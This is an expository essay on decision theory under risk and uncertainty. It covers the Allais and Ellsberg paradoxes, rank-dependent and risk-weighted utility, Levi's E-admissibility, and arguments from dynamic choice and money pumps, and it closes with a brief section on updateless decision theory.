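Dreier suggests asking people whether they distinguish the outcomes as the theorist does. This should work for the mother with one treat. Baccelli and Mongin doubt it would work for Allais's choices, because someone who says she wanted to avoid regret has not said how regret affects her evaluation, or whether she would put it in the same cells of the table as the theorist does.

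Other choices offer better evidence, because a real concern should affect the sample chooser's behaviour wherever the same outcome can occur. If having refused a certain million lowers her utility for "nothing" by 5, she should also prefer a certain million to an 80% chance of $5 million, which would be worth only 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.2. Without this reduction, the gamble would be worth 1.2 and she would take it. An experimenter could estimate her utilities from gambles that do not involve a certain prize, and then offer her this choice. If she chose A and D but took the 80% chance, the reduction of 5 would not reflect a real concern.

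Each concern should also lead to different choices. People who act on regret should show the Allais pattern when the options have separate draws, but not when the same tickets decide both. That change should not affect the choices of people who act on disappointment. A mother who cares about fairness should refuse to use a coin that she knows will land heads, even if her children believe it is fair.

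We could separate feelings from attitudes to risk by asking people to choose for a stranger who will receive the prize without hearing about the gamble, and by never telling the choosers the result. Neither the chooser nor the stranger could then feel regret or disappointment about the draw. If people still chose A and D as often as they do for themselves, the richer-outcomes view could no longer explain Allais's choices in its usual way.

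## Keeping the outcomes and weakening the axiom

On the weaker-axiom view, "$0" is the same outcome under B as under D, and the sample chooser may reasonably want A and D. A theory that permits this must drop at least part of the sure-thing principle. Most theorists who take this route keep the other assumptions: options form a complete and transitive ranking, preferences are continuous, and nobody chooses an option that offers worse chances at every level of winnings.

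### From weighting probabilities to weighting ranks

To let a chooser treat probabilities non-linearly, early theories of probability weighting replaced each probability p with a weight w(p), multiplied it by the utility of the outcome and added up the products. This method violates stochastic dominance. Suppose w(p) = p² and utility equals dollars. A certain $100 has a value of 100. A coin flip that pays $100 on heads and $101 on tails is better, but its value is only 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 101 = 50.25, because the two weights add up to 0.5 instead of 1. If w exaggerates small probabilities instead, replacing one prize with several slightly smaller ones that share its probability can raise an option's value, even though it makes the option worse. Only w(p) = p avoids both problems.

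The economist John Quiggin found a way around this in the early 1980s, now called *rank-dependent utility*. It starts from a different way of writing expected utility, which Richard Pettigrew sets out in *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014):

1. Put the possible outcomes in order from worst to best.
2. Start with the utility of the worst outcome, which the chooser gets at the very least.
3. For each step up to the next outcome, multiply the gain in utility by the probability of doing at least that well, and add the result.

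For option B this gives 0 + 0.99 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 1.04, the same expected utility as before. Rank-dependent utility changes only the third step, where it applies w to the probability of doing at least that well:

V = u(x₁) + Σ w(P(xᵢ or better)) · (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)), summed from i = 2 to n.

Dominance now holds, because w never falls as the probability rises. If one option has at least as good a chance as another of reaching every level of winnings, its weight at every step is at least as high, so its total cannot be lower. The coin offer is worth 100 + 0.25 × 1 = 100.25, which is more than 100.

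An outcome's weight is w(the chance of doing at least that well) minus w(the chance of doing better). The weights add up to 1, and each depends on the outcome's rank among the possible outcomes as well as on its probability.

### Independence among options that rank the states alike

Rank-dependent utility still satisfies a restricted form of the sure-thing principle. Two acts are *comonotonic* if no state pays more than another under one act and less under the other. Under the *comonotonic sure-thing principle*, changing a common consequence cannot reverse a preference between two acts if all four acts, the original pair and the changed pair, are comonotonic with one another.

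In the horse race from the first section, the bets f and g both pay $20 if horse 1 wins, less if horse 2 wins and more if horse 3 wins. If the organiser raises the common $20 to $40, each bet still pays least on horse 2 and most on horse 3, so the restricted axiom applies and the preference must stay the same. If he raises it to $50, g′ pays more on horse 1 than on horse 3, whereas f pays more on horse 3. The restricted axiom then allows the preference to change, but the full principle still forbids it.

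Allais's tickets are another example. Ticket 1 pays less than tickets 12 to 100 under B but more under C.

Wakker shows that restoring the full sure-thing principle brings back expected utility in every version of rank-dependent utility that had been derived from axioms by 1996. These versions therefore differ from expected utility only in how much of the principle they require. The proof needs many outcomes or finely divisible events. His five-state example from the first section fits rank-dependent utility and obeys the full principle, but no expected utility formula fits it.

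### Buchak's third element

Quiggin offered his theory as a description of how people choose. Lara Buchak uses the same formula as a standard of rationality and calls it *risk-weighted expected utility*. She writes r for the weighting function, so an option with three possible outcomes is worth

u(x₁) + r(P(x₂ or better)) · (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + r(P(x₃)) · (u(x₃) − u(x₂)).

Her usual example of a cautious chooser has r(p) = p². Applied to the sample chooser, whose utilities are 0, 1 and 1.5, it gives:

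| Option | Calculation | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5 | 0.9851 |
| C | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| D | 0.10² × 1.5 | 0.015 |

She chooses A and D, without any extra feeling attached to "nothing". The weight of ticket 1 differs between the two problems. In the choice between A and B it is the worst ticket to draw, and its weight is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. In the choice between C and D it ranks above the 89 losing tickets, and its weight is only 0.11² − 0.10² = 0.0021. In both problems the riskier option gives up a million on ticket 1 for an extra 0.5 of utility on tickets 2 to 11, which is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. That gain is smaller than the 0.0199 she would lose by choosing B over A, but larger than the 0.0021 she loses by choosing D over C.

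The result holds for a range of utilities. With r(p) = p², she picks A and D whenever u($5M) is between 1.21 and 2.99.

A chooser who uses squared weighting values each option at the average utility of the worse of two independent draws from it, because the chance that both draws reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does.

Buchak argues that preferences combine three attitudes: how much a person values each outcome, how likely she thinks it is, and how she trades off the worst cases against the best. Expected utility theory includes only the first two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between two cups and none. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first cup but wants to be sure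 of getting some coffee. Under expected utility theory, both preferences imply that a second cup adds less utility than the first, which is false of the second drinker.

A theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin illustrates the same point with money. If someone who maximises expected utility would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 however rich they were, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, no matter how large. Someone with linear utility and squared weighting also refuses the small bet, but accepts the large one if the possible gain is more than $3,000.

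This shows that caution about small bets need not come from the diminishing marginal utility of money, and that a theory with only one way to represent caution cannot distinguish that source from others. It does not establish that a rational person may weight ranks however she likes.

### Telling curved utility from weighted chances

If the attitude to risk is a separate element, we should be able to detect it from people's choices, but some choices can't distinguish it from a curved utility function. The woman in the first section who had a square-root utility curve was indifferent between $25 and an even chance of $100. A woman with linear utility who squares the probability of winning is also indifferent, because 0.5² × 100 = 25. For any gamble that pays x dollars with probability p and otherwise nothing, the first woman calculates p√x and the second calculates p²x, which is the square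 of p√x. They rank all such gambles in the same order, so we can't tell them apart by their choices among these gambles.

The two women value gambles with two prizes differently. The first values an even chance of $36 or $100 the same as $64 for certain, because the gamble's average utility to her is (6 + 10)/2 = 8, the square root of 64. The second values it at the lower prize plus a quarter of the $64 difference between the prizes, which is 36 + 0.25 × 64 = $52.

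*Testing and Characterizing Properties of Nonadditive Measures* (Wakker, 2001) gives a general test that doesn't require knowing anyone's utilities. The test starts with Allais's options C and D and reduces the $5 million prize until the chooser is indifferent between them. For the sample chooser with squared weighting, this happens when the prize has a utility of 1.21. The common consequence on tickets 12 to 100 is then changed from nothing to $1 million, which turns the options into A and a less generous B. Someone who maximises expected utility stays indifferent, whatever her utility curve. The sample chooser now values A at 1 and the new B at 0.9822, so she strictly prefers A. The prizes on tickets 1 to 11 haven't changed, so neither have the differences in utility between them. Tickets 2 to 11 ranked highest both times, so their weight hasn't changed either, and her new preference must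 come from a change in the weight of ticket 1.

The inference assumes that rank-dependent utility describes the chooser's preferences. Regret or disappointment could shift her preference in the same way, so the test can distinguish probability weighting from curvature of the utility function, but not from richer outcomes that include these feelings.

Real answers are also noisy. Experimenters usually look for outright reversals, which are easier to observe than exact indifference. In 1994, Wakker and two colleagues tested the comonotonic principle against the full one, using known probabilities, and found that the general form of rank-dependent utility did not improve on expected utility. It may help only if the weights follow a more specific pattern.

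Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, has similar difficulty separating beliefs from utilities. In his simulations, choices under unknown probabilities provided little information about either one on its own. Replacing some of them with choices under known probabilities narrowed the estimates by less than 1%, even though such choices should in principle reveal the utilities.

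### When the probabilities are unknown

As the second section showed, weighting a single probability for each colour cannot explain Ellsberg's bets. David Schmeidler, an economist, went a step further in 1989 by attaching weights to the events themselves. In his theory, *Choquet expected utility*, a *capacity* v gives every event a number between 0 and 1. The impossible event gets 0, the certain event gets 1, and adding states to an event never lowers its number. Unlike probabilities, the numbers for two separate events need not add up to the number for their union. The value of an act is

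u(x₁) + Σ v(xᵢ or better) · (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)),

which is the rank-dependent formula with v in place of w(P).

A bettor could accept the known chances, 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow", but give black and yellow only 1/9 each. Those two add up to 4/9 less than 2/3, and the gap reflects her reluctance to rely on either colour alone.

Itzhak Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed another rule, *maxmin expected utility*, in the same year. The bettor has a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and she values each bet at the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it. For Ellsberg's urn, the set contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3. The table below shows the value of each bet, with a utility of 1 for $100 and 0 for nothing. The Choquet column uses the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustrative figures, including 4/9 for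 "red or yellow".

| Bet | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility | Choquet value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 | 1/9 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 | 4/9 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Under either rule, she bets on red in the first choice and on "black or yellow" in the second. Under maxmin, the value of the shared yellow prize depends on which bet it is added to. The worst urn for a bet on black has 60 yellow balls and no black ones, so adding the prize raises her chance of winning there from zero to two in three. Adding it to a bet on red doesn't improve the worst case, because the urn may contain no yellow balls.

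Maxmin is very pessimistic, since it values a bet on black as if the urn had no black balls. A milder rule takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utilities. She still makes Ellsberg's choices if the highest gets less than half the weight, and makes the opposite choices if it gets more than half. Another variant mixes the lowest expected utility with the expected utility under her best estimate of the probabilities, such as that black and yellow are equally common. She then makes Ellsberg's choices as long as she is not completely confident in the estimate.

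Wakker points out that people's choices in the Ellsberg paradox show only that they are *more* pessimistic about unknown chances than about known ones, while their choices in the Allais paradox show pessimism even when every chance is known.

### Prospect theory and betweenness

The best-known theory in this family, *cumulative prospect theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), describes how people choose, not how they should. In it, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, and rank-dependent weights apply separately to gains and losses. As Helzner notes, using the theory as a standard changes the question from whether someone chooses well to whether she chooses like other people.

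Experimenters usually find weights with an *inverse-S* shape, which, unlike Buchak's squared weights, give extra weight to small chances of the best results as well as of the worst. Squared weighting cannot produce the common-ratio effect, because dividing both chances of winning by four divides both values by 16 and so leaves their order unchanged. To see how inverse-S weighting can produce it, suppose that 80% counts as 60%, 25% as 29% and 20% as 26%, and that utility is linear in money. An 80% chance of $4,000 is then worth 0.60 × 4,000 = 2,400, less than a certain $3,000. But a 20% chance of $4,000 is worth 0.26 × 4,000 = 1,040, more than a 25% chance of $3,000, which is worth 0.29 × 3,000 = 870.

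A shifting reference point is a rival explanation of the original Allais pattern. The philosopher James Joyce argues that a person offered a guaranteed million comes to see it as hers, and then treats B's chance of nothing as a chance of losing it. Buchak and Joyce agree that such shifts are irrational. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, looks for evidence in a study by Adam Oliver, who gave 38 people a health version of Allais's choices. Fourteen showed the pattern, and seven of them explained both choices. Two gave reasons that fit rank-dependent weights, two gave reasons that fit a shifting reference point, and three mixed the two. Seven people are too few to show which explanation is more common, but their answers suggest that both occur.

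Other theories weaken independence differently. *Betweenness* requires only that a mixture of two lotteries is never better than both or worse than both, so a coin toss between two equally good lotteries is as good as either. *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* (Fishburn, 1988) surveys several such theories. In one of them, *weighted utility*, each outcome has its own weight, and a lottery's value is the average utility of its outcomes, with each utility weighted by the outcome's probability times its weight. If "nothing" has six times the weight of any other prize, B is worth 1.04 ÷ 1.05 = 0.990, C is worth 0.020 and D is worth 0.027, so the sample chooser again takes A and D. The extra weight depends on the prize itself rather than its rank. Betweenness still rules out the preference of the mother who would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child, unless the outcomes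 include fairness.

### Levi's alternative: keeping independence and dropping comparability

All the theories above assume that a rational person can rank any two options. In response to Allais, the philosopher Isaac Levi dropped this assumption and kept independence. On his account, a person may have no settled utility for $5 million, just as she may have no settled probability for black.

Suppose the sample chooser has not settled where u($5M) lies between 1.05 and 1.5. At 1.05, A has a higher expected utility than B (1 against 0.995), and C has a higher expected utility than D (0.11 against 0.105). At 1.5, B and D are better. Levi calls an option *E-admissible* if it has the highest expected utility under at least one of the utility functions and probability distributions that the person has not ruled out. Both options in each problem are therefore E-admissible. Each utility function in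 her set obeys independence, but her choice of A does not express a preference for A over B, so she can then choose D without contradicting herself.

Levi adds further steps for choosing among the admissible options. The last is to choose the one whose worst outcome is best. This selects A over B, because A guarantees a million, but it does not decide between C and D, because the worst outcome of both is nothing. The theory therefore allows the usual pattern but explains only the choice of A over B. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that either bet is admissible in each of Ellsberg's urn choices, so admissibility alone cannot explain why most people bet the same way.

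Being unable to rank two options is different from being indifferent between them. A woman torn between the army and the priesthood may still be torn if the army raises its pay slightly, whereas someone indifferent between them would then enlist.

Choices between pairs also don't determine what Levi's theory allows from larger sets. Suppose a person has two possible rankings, x above y above z and the reverse. The theory allows her to choose y over x, and to choose y over z. But it doesn't allow her to choose y when she is offered all three, because neither ranking puts y first. Helzner observes that a theory like this does not give each option a single value to maximise. That makes it hard to measure how closely someone follows the theory, and because the theory is permissive, it is hard to refute with a pair of choices.

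### What the full principle was good for

Among philosophers, the most discussed objection to weaker axioms concerns choices made in sequence. Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, argues that risk-weighted choosers can adopt a plan that does worse in every state than another plan open to them, a failing related to the money pumps in the next section. Briggs also points out that even in a single choice, people who abandon the sure-thing principle lose a valuable way to simplify their decision.

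Unlike Savage, the sample chooser can't set aside tickets 12 to 100 without considering what they pay, because their payouts determine how much ticket 1 matters. She also can't replace part of a gamble with a single figure for what that part is worth. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) gives an example with squared weighting and three equally likely outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 2. The whole gamble is worth 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. An even chance of 0 or 1 is worth 1/4 on its own. If we put 1/4 in place of the two lower outcomes, the gamble's value drops to 4/9, although the gamble itself hasn't changed. Under expected utility, both calculations would give 1.

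Buchak accepts that her theory has some drawbacks but denies that they make its followers irrational. She sees the need for more detail as an advantage, because a person who cares about how outcomes are spread ought to look at the actual outcomes. This answer commits her to describing a decision in full, and Thoma and Weisberg base their main objection on that commitment.

### A certain million in an uncertain life

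A million dollars is not a final outcome, because its new owner may fall ill, lose the money in a lawsuit or make a lifelong friend in the house she buys with it. If the theory applies only to fully described outcomes, then A is also a gamble, over all the ways a life with an extra million might go.

Thoma and Weisberg model this by replacing each prize with a bell curve centred on the prize's utility. They set the utility of $1 million at 1 and of $5 million at 2, and give each curve a standard deviation of 0.2. With squared weighting, A is then worth 0.887 and B 0.900, so the risk-averse chooser takes B. She still takes D over C, and both choices now maximize expected utility.

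The same thing happens to the sample chooser, for whom $5 million is worth 1.5:

| Option | Value with fixed prizes | Value in an uncertain life |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.887 |
| B | 0.985 | 0.894 |
| C | 0.012 | −0.0786 |
| D | 0.015 | −0.0775 |

We can explain the reversal by considering the worse of two draws. Two draws from A always give the same prize, so which is worse depends only on luck in the rest of her life, and this lowers A's value by 0.113. Two draws from B sometimes give different prizes, and then the draw with the worse prize is usually the worse one. Uncertainty about the rest of her life therefore lowers B's value by less, about 0.091. The gap between these two reductions is larger than A's original lead of 0.015.

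Making the agent more cautious does not restore the pattern in Thoma and Weisberg's model. They tried r(p) = pˣ with exponents up to 10 and found that C overtakes D before A overtakes B. The pattern returns if life is more predictable. With a standard deviation of 0.1, exponents from 2.05 to almost 2.9 produce it, but at 0.19 only a narrow range between 2.5 and 2.6 does. Even 0.2 seems unrealistically small, because it implies more than 99.9999% confidence that an ordinary life will turn out worse than one would normally expect with the million. Thoma and Weisberg also consider an exponent of 2 extreme, since it leads someone with linear utility to refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $299. They argue that a pattern as common as Allais's should not depend on such special numbers.

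Buchak has two replies. First, she argues that bell curves misrepresent the effect of money. A million opens up many good possibilities and makes the worst ones much less likely, so the curve for a life with the money should have a long tail on the left, and the curve for a life without it a long tail on the right. She also thinks $5 million is worth less than twice as much as $1 million to most people. If it is worth 1.3 times as much, then with squared weighting and strongly skewed curves, the Allais pattern persists up to a spread of 0.17. At that limit, a life with the million has a 0.3% chance of falling below the midpoint between the two, and a life without it has the same chance of rising above that midpoint.

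The other reply is that people take the thought experiment at face value and treat the million as good in itself, much as someone considering a trolley problem doesn't propose to jump onto the tracks. In MacCrimmon's study, half or more of the executives, depending on the version, judged the reasoning for Allais's pattern more logical. If people are wrong to ignore the uncertainty, they are misapplying sound reasoning, and her theory still explains why that reasoning is sound where it applies.

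Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, claim to find technical and philosophical problems with both replies. The first reply improves on the bell curves, but Buchak concedes that her figures are speculative, and nobody knows how people who choose A and D picture the rest of their lives. The second supports the weaker axiom as an account of what a rational person may care about, but makes it matter less in practice, since someone deciding whether to change jobs or insure her house has no certain outcome to choose. Thoma and Weisberg report Buchak's own observation that, under plausible assumptions, followers of her theory and of expected utility make nearly the same choices once they take the whole of life into account.

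## Whether breaking the axiom leads to self-defeating choices over time

Allais's subjects make one decision and then wait for the draw. The best-known philosophical objection to weaker axioms is about people who decide after learning part of the result. In that situation, according to the objection, someone who would choose both A and D will make plans that she later wants to abandon, and will pay to protect herself from her own future choices.

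### The Allais choice in two stages

Suppose the organiser runs the first Allais problem in two stages. If he draws a ticket from 12 to 100, the chooser gets $1 million at once. If he draws one from 1 to 11, he tells her so without naming the number, and she chooses between $1 million and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Howard Raiffa used a decision tree with this structure in 1968 to argue against Allais's pattern, as Lotito recounts in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*.

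Before the draw, the sample chooser with squared weighting can plan to take the million, which amounts to option A, or the gamble, which amounts to option B. She values these plans at 1 and 0.9851, so she plans to take the million. If the organiser then announces that the ticket is between 1 and 11, the million is still worth 1 to her, but the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 1.5 = 1.24, so she takes the gamble.

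She knew from the start that she might face this choice and what it would offer. Only the weights have changed. Before the draw, ticket 1 had a weight of 0.0199 in option B, about twice the combined weight of tickets 2 to 11. After the announcement, its weight is 0.174, about a fifth of theirs. Someone who maximises expected utility gives ticket 1 a tenth of their combined weight at both times, and so never has a reason to switch.

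In the second problem, where tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing, the sample chooser plans to gamble and then does. A more cautious person might take the certain million on hearing the announcement. She would keep to her plan in the first problem, but in the second she would plan on D but end up with C. Anyone who wants A and D will break a plan in one of the two problems, unless she is indifferent at the second stage or lets her choice there depend on what the other 89 tickets would have paid.

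### Paying for fewer options and less information

Suppose that before the draw, a lawyer offers the sample chooser a contract that forces her to take the million. Without it she expects to end up with option B, so she will give up as much as 1 − 0.9851 = 0.0149 in utility for the contract. If her utility is proportional to money up to $1 million, she would pay up to $14,900 to remove an option that she could decline without the contract.

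She will also accept a loss to avoid free information. Suppose she can choose between A and B now, or first hear whether the ticket is between 1 and 11. If she hears that it is, she will gamble, so she would end up with B instead of the A she could choose now. She would again give up as much as 0.0149 to avoid hearing it.

Someone who maximises expected utility has no such reason to avoid information. Whatever she learns, she can still do what she would have done without it, and she changes course only if the news makes another option better in expectation. Her expected utility, averaged over everything she might learn, therefore cannot fall. (She may still refuse unpleasant news, but then the news itself is part of the outcome.) Unlike the students in the Hawaii experiment who paid to wait for their exam results, the sample chooser pays to avoid information, because it would change her choice.

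### Hammond's argument

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond generalised the problem. His argument needs three premises:

1. *Dynamic consistency*: at each later point, the agent carries out the plan that she judged best at the start.
2. *Forward-looking choice*: at each point, she chooses only by what can still happen.
3. *Irrelevance of structure*: two plans are equally good if they give the same chances of the same outcomes, however the tree arranges the draws and decisions.

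Suppose an agent prefers lottery P to lottery P′. She faces a decision tree in which she receives lottery Q with probability 1 − λ and otherwise chooses between P and P′. When she reaches that choice, Q is no longer possible, so by the second premise she chooses P. By the first premise, choosing P must have been part of the plan she judged best at the start. By the third premise, that plan is the lottery λP + (1 − λ)Q, and the plan she rejected is λP′ + (1 − λ)Q. She therefore prefers the first mixture to the second. Since the argument works for any Q and any λ, her preferences satisfy the independence axiom.

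Discussions of the argument often leave out the third premise. *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), by the philosopher Edward McClennen, quotes Hammond as saying that the structure of the tree "must be irrelevant to the consequences" of acceptable behaviour.

A similar tree applies to Ellsberg's urn. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the bettor chooses between red and black. A forward-looking bettor makes the same choice whether a yellow ball would have paid $100 or nothing, so she can't carry out both of the plans preferred in Ellsberg's example.

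Hammond's *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022) restates the theorem in terms of mistakes. A consequence is predictably regrettable if it results from an error that should have been apparent beforehand, like overpaying for Savage's car radio. Neither bad luck nor the feeling of regret is enough to make it so. Hammond proves that someone's preferences can guide her through every finite decision tree without such consequences if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a version of the sure-thing principle. This result also excludes Levi's theory, because that theory allows options that the chooser cannot rank.

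Hammond contrasts his approach with Gilboa's test, in which people ask themselves whether they regret breaking an axiom. Someone could pass that test by standing by A and D, yet in the two-stage problem still end up with a plan she had ranked second. But this counts as a mistake only under the theorem's assumption that she looks forward at each point. An agent who does not accept that assumption can keep both her preferences and her plan.

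### Three ways through the tree

Decision theorists distinguish three kinds of agent that might have Allais's preferences. A *naive* agent adopts the plan that looks best and doesn't ask whether it will carry the plan out. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choices and adopts the best plan among those it will follow. A *resolute* agent adopts the best plan and follows it, even where it would choose differently if starting afresh.

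Lotito illustrates the difference with Hammond's 1976 example. Someone most wants to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop, but will not want to stop once addicted. The naive person starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. The sophisticated person never starts, and the resolute person starts and then stops as planned.

In the two-stage Allais problem, suppose that the contract with the lawyer costs 0.01 in utility. The values below are those the sample chooser would assign before the draw:

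| Agent | Value without the contract on offer | Value with the contract on offer | Choice on tickets 1–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.9851 | 0.9851 (declines it) | Gamble |
| Sophisticated | 0.9851 | 0.99 (buys it) | Gamble, unless bound |
| Resolute | 1 | 1 (declines it) | $1 million |

The naive agent declines the contract because it expects to follow its plan anyway. The sophisticated agent does better by paying for the contract, but the resolute agent keeps to its plan without paying. The resolute agent gives something up only on tickets 1 to 11, where it takes a million, worth 1, over a gamble that a forward-looking agent would value at 1.24.

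Authors disagree on whether the sophisticated agent is dynamically consistent. It carries out every plan it adopts, as Lotito emphasises, but it does not carry out the plan it ranked first.

### Money pumps

A naive agent can lose money just because it fails to anticipate its own choices, so its losses are weak evidence against its preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) therefore requires that the agent know the whole sequence of offers in advance. The agent falls into a money pump if, even with this knowledge, it pays for something it could have kept for free.

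The sophisticated agent meets this definition in a small variation on the two-stage problem. Suppose she already has the certain million. An exploiter offers to leave her alone for a fee. If she declines, and the ticket is between 1 and 11, he will offer to swap her million for the gamble. She could keep the million for free by refusing both offers. But she knows she would accept the swap, so she pays the fee. She then has a million minus the fee, whichever ticket is drawn.

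*On The Independence Axiom* originally presented sophisticated choice as a way to avoid money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in a comment that sophisticated agents who violate independence can be money-pumped, on the usual definition of sophistication, and the essay now includes a correction. Another commenter claimed that an exploiter could take money from such an agent without limit by repeatedly changing what it would be offered later. Someone pointed out in reply that this scheme works only if the agent is wrong about the future each time, and would also ruin an agent who maximises expected utility.

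Gustafsson has a second pump that doesn't depend on what the agent would choose after hearing about tickets 1 to 11. An exploiter tosses a fair coin and gives the sample chooser option C on heads or option B on tails. He will then offer to exchange C for D if it landed heads, or B for A if it landed tails, for a fee of 0.002 in utility. She prefers D to C by 0.0029 and A to B by 0.0149, so she would accept either exchange.

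But an even chance of A or D gives the same overall chances as an even chance of B or C: 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. Before the toss, she therefore expects the exchanges to cost her 0.002 and gain her nothing. If the exploiter offers to cancel them for 0.001, she will accept, although she could have refused every offer and paid nothing. Gustafsson uses the same structure against Ellsberg's preferences.

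Both pumps end as soon as the agent pays, so the argument does not require her to trust her own judgement after an irrational choice. It does assume that she chooses by looking forward, which Gustafsson calls *decision-tree separability*, and that she prefers each option by enough to pay some small fee for it. The second pump also assumes that she prefers a smaller fee when the chances of each prize are the same, which a risk-averse person can readily accept. Finally, Gustafsson assumes that if preferences would force someone to act irrationally in at least one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

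Not all philosophers accept that exploitability is a sign of irrationality. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz constructs a money pump that works even against an agent with foresight, but only if the exploiter keeps making offers. He questions whether vulnerability to such a pump proves anything about the victim's preferences.

### Whether a rational agent can stick to its plan

A resolute agent refuses the swap in the first pump and the exchanges in the second, so it has no reason to pay anyone to go away. McClennen defends this as a rational way to choose. An agent that can adopt the best plan and follow it does better, by the standard it used when planning, than one that must pay to restrain itself. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, raises a similar objection to Gustafsson, asking why an agent couldn't look at the whole decision tree, choose the best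 path and remember it.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends a similar position with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She tosses a coin and it favours Ann. Bob argues that she should toss again, since she prefers a toss to simply giving Ann the treat. If she considered only what could still happen, she would have to agree every time Ann won. She refuses because Bob has already had his chance.

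Machina argues that a risk someone has borne can still matter after it has passed. On this account, the sample chooser still counts tickets 12 to 100 after she learns that the ticket is between 1 and 11. She compares 1 with 0.9851, as before, and still prefers the million. She is therefore acting in line with her preferences, which at that point take into account the risk she has just run.

Gustafsson objects that resolute choice sounds reasonable only until someone spells out how it works. He distinguishes six versions. In the simplest, the agent prefers the gamble when she has to choose but takes the million anyway. Gustafsson considers this irrational because a preference is supposed to take into account everything the agent cares about. By then, the plan that helped her get what she wanted earlier no longer serves her preferences.

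Alternatively, adopting the plan might change her preferences, so that she now wants the million. She would then escape the pump by giving up the preferences she was meant to be defending. Gustafsson writes that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". Or the plan might make deviating impossible. It would then work like the lawyer's contract, a further option that the original tree didn't contain and that an exploiter could charge for.

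She might instead care about keeping to her plans, either as a second-order desire or as part of the outcome. Gustafsson replies that any such desire belongs among her ordinary preferences, and that it would be irrational to care about an old plan for its own sake once the reasons for adopting it are gone. In the sixth version, she follows a plan only when she doesn't prefer to deviate. This can help an agent with incomplete preferences, but not the sample chooser, who strictly prefers the gamble.

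These objections are strong against someone who considers only what can still happen, wants the gamble and makes herself take the million anyway. They are weaker against Machina's chooser, because they assume that tickets she did not draw cannot give her a reason to prefer the million. P2 requires her to ignore tickets 12 to 100 before the draw, and separability requires her to ignore them afterwards. Someone who rejects P2 can reject separability too, but the second rejection is harder to defend because after the draw she can no longer get one of those tickets.

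Two women now face the same choice between a million and the gamble. The other 89 tickets would have paid the first woman a million and the second nothing. On Machina's account, the first should take the million and the second should gamble, although their prospects are identical. The mother has a good reason to care about the past, because the toss made it fair for Ann to have the treat. It's harder to see what the first woman gains by taking account of a million she didn't receive. She would also have to remember every risk she had ever run, since any of them might affect what she should do now.

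Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, argues that the charge of self-defeat fails whether someone values a way of taking risks in its own right or only as a means to good outcomes. In the first case, we can't show that her choices over time frustrate her ends. In the second, she can avoid the harmful sequence of choices without giving up her attitude to risk. This defends a permissive view of rationality, but an agent who is in fact sophisticated and unable to commit still faces the practical disadvantage.

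The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1988 that dropping independence leads to a kind of incoherence over time, whereas dropping the complete ordering, as Levi does, need not. At the second stage, for example, the sample chooser values the gamble exactly as much as a certain prize with a utility of 1.24. With the gamble in place, she values the two-stage lottery at only 0.9851 and prefers a certain million. If the organiser replaces the gamble with that prize, she values the lottery at 1.003 and prefers it to the million, so her preference now depends on a swap that she will be indifferent to at the second stage.

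### Agents that keep caring about what did not happen

Researchers on decision theory for AI have developed *updateless decision theory*, which resembles resolute choice. A *policy* specifies what an agent will do after each possible observation. Before observing anything, an updateless agent picks the policy that looks best, and it follows that policy whatever it later observes.

In a standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, a forward-looking agent gains nothing by paying. An updateless agent still pays, because before the toss the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, and refusing is worth nothing.

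In a 2022 comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*, the researcher Scott Garrabrant calls expected utility maximisation a mistake. He says every argument for utility that he knows of assumes or implies that, after an observation, "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently". This accurately describes Hammond's second premise, which an updateless agent rejects.

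The essay concludes that updateless agents violate independence. A commenter replied that such an agent can still satisfy independence when it chooses among policies. The example with the predictor supports this, because the agent paid after calculating the expected value of each policy with a fixed utility for money. It breaks forward-looking choice, but its ranking of policies is linear in the probabilities. Another commenter, who wrote the original description of updateless decision theory, said that the description used expected utility for mathematical uncertainty as a temporary placeholder, and that what should replace it remains an open question.

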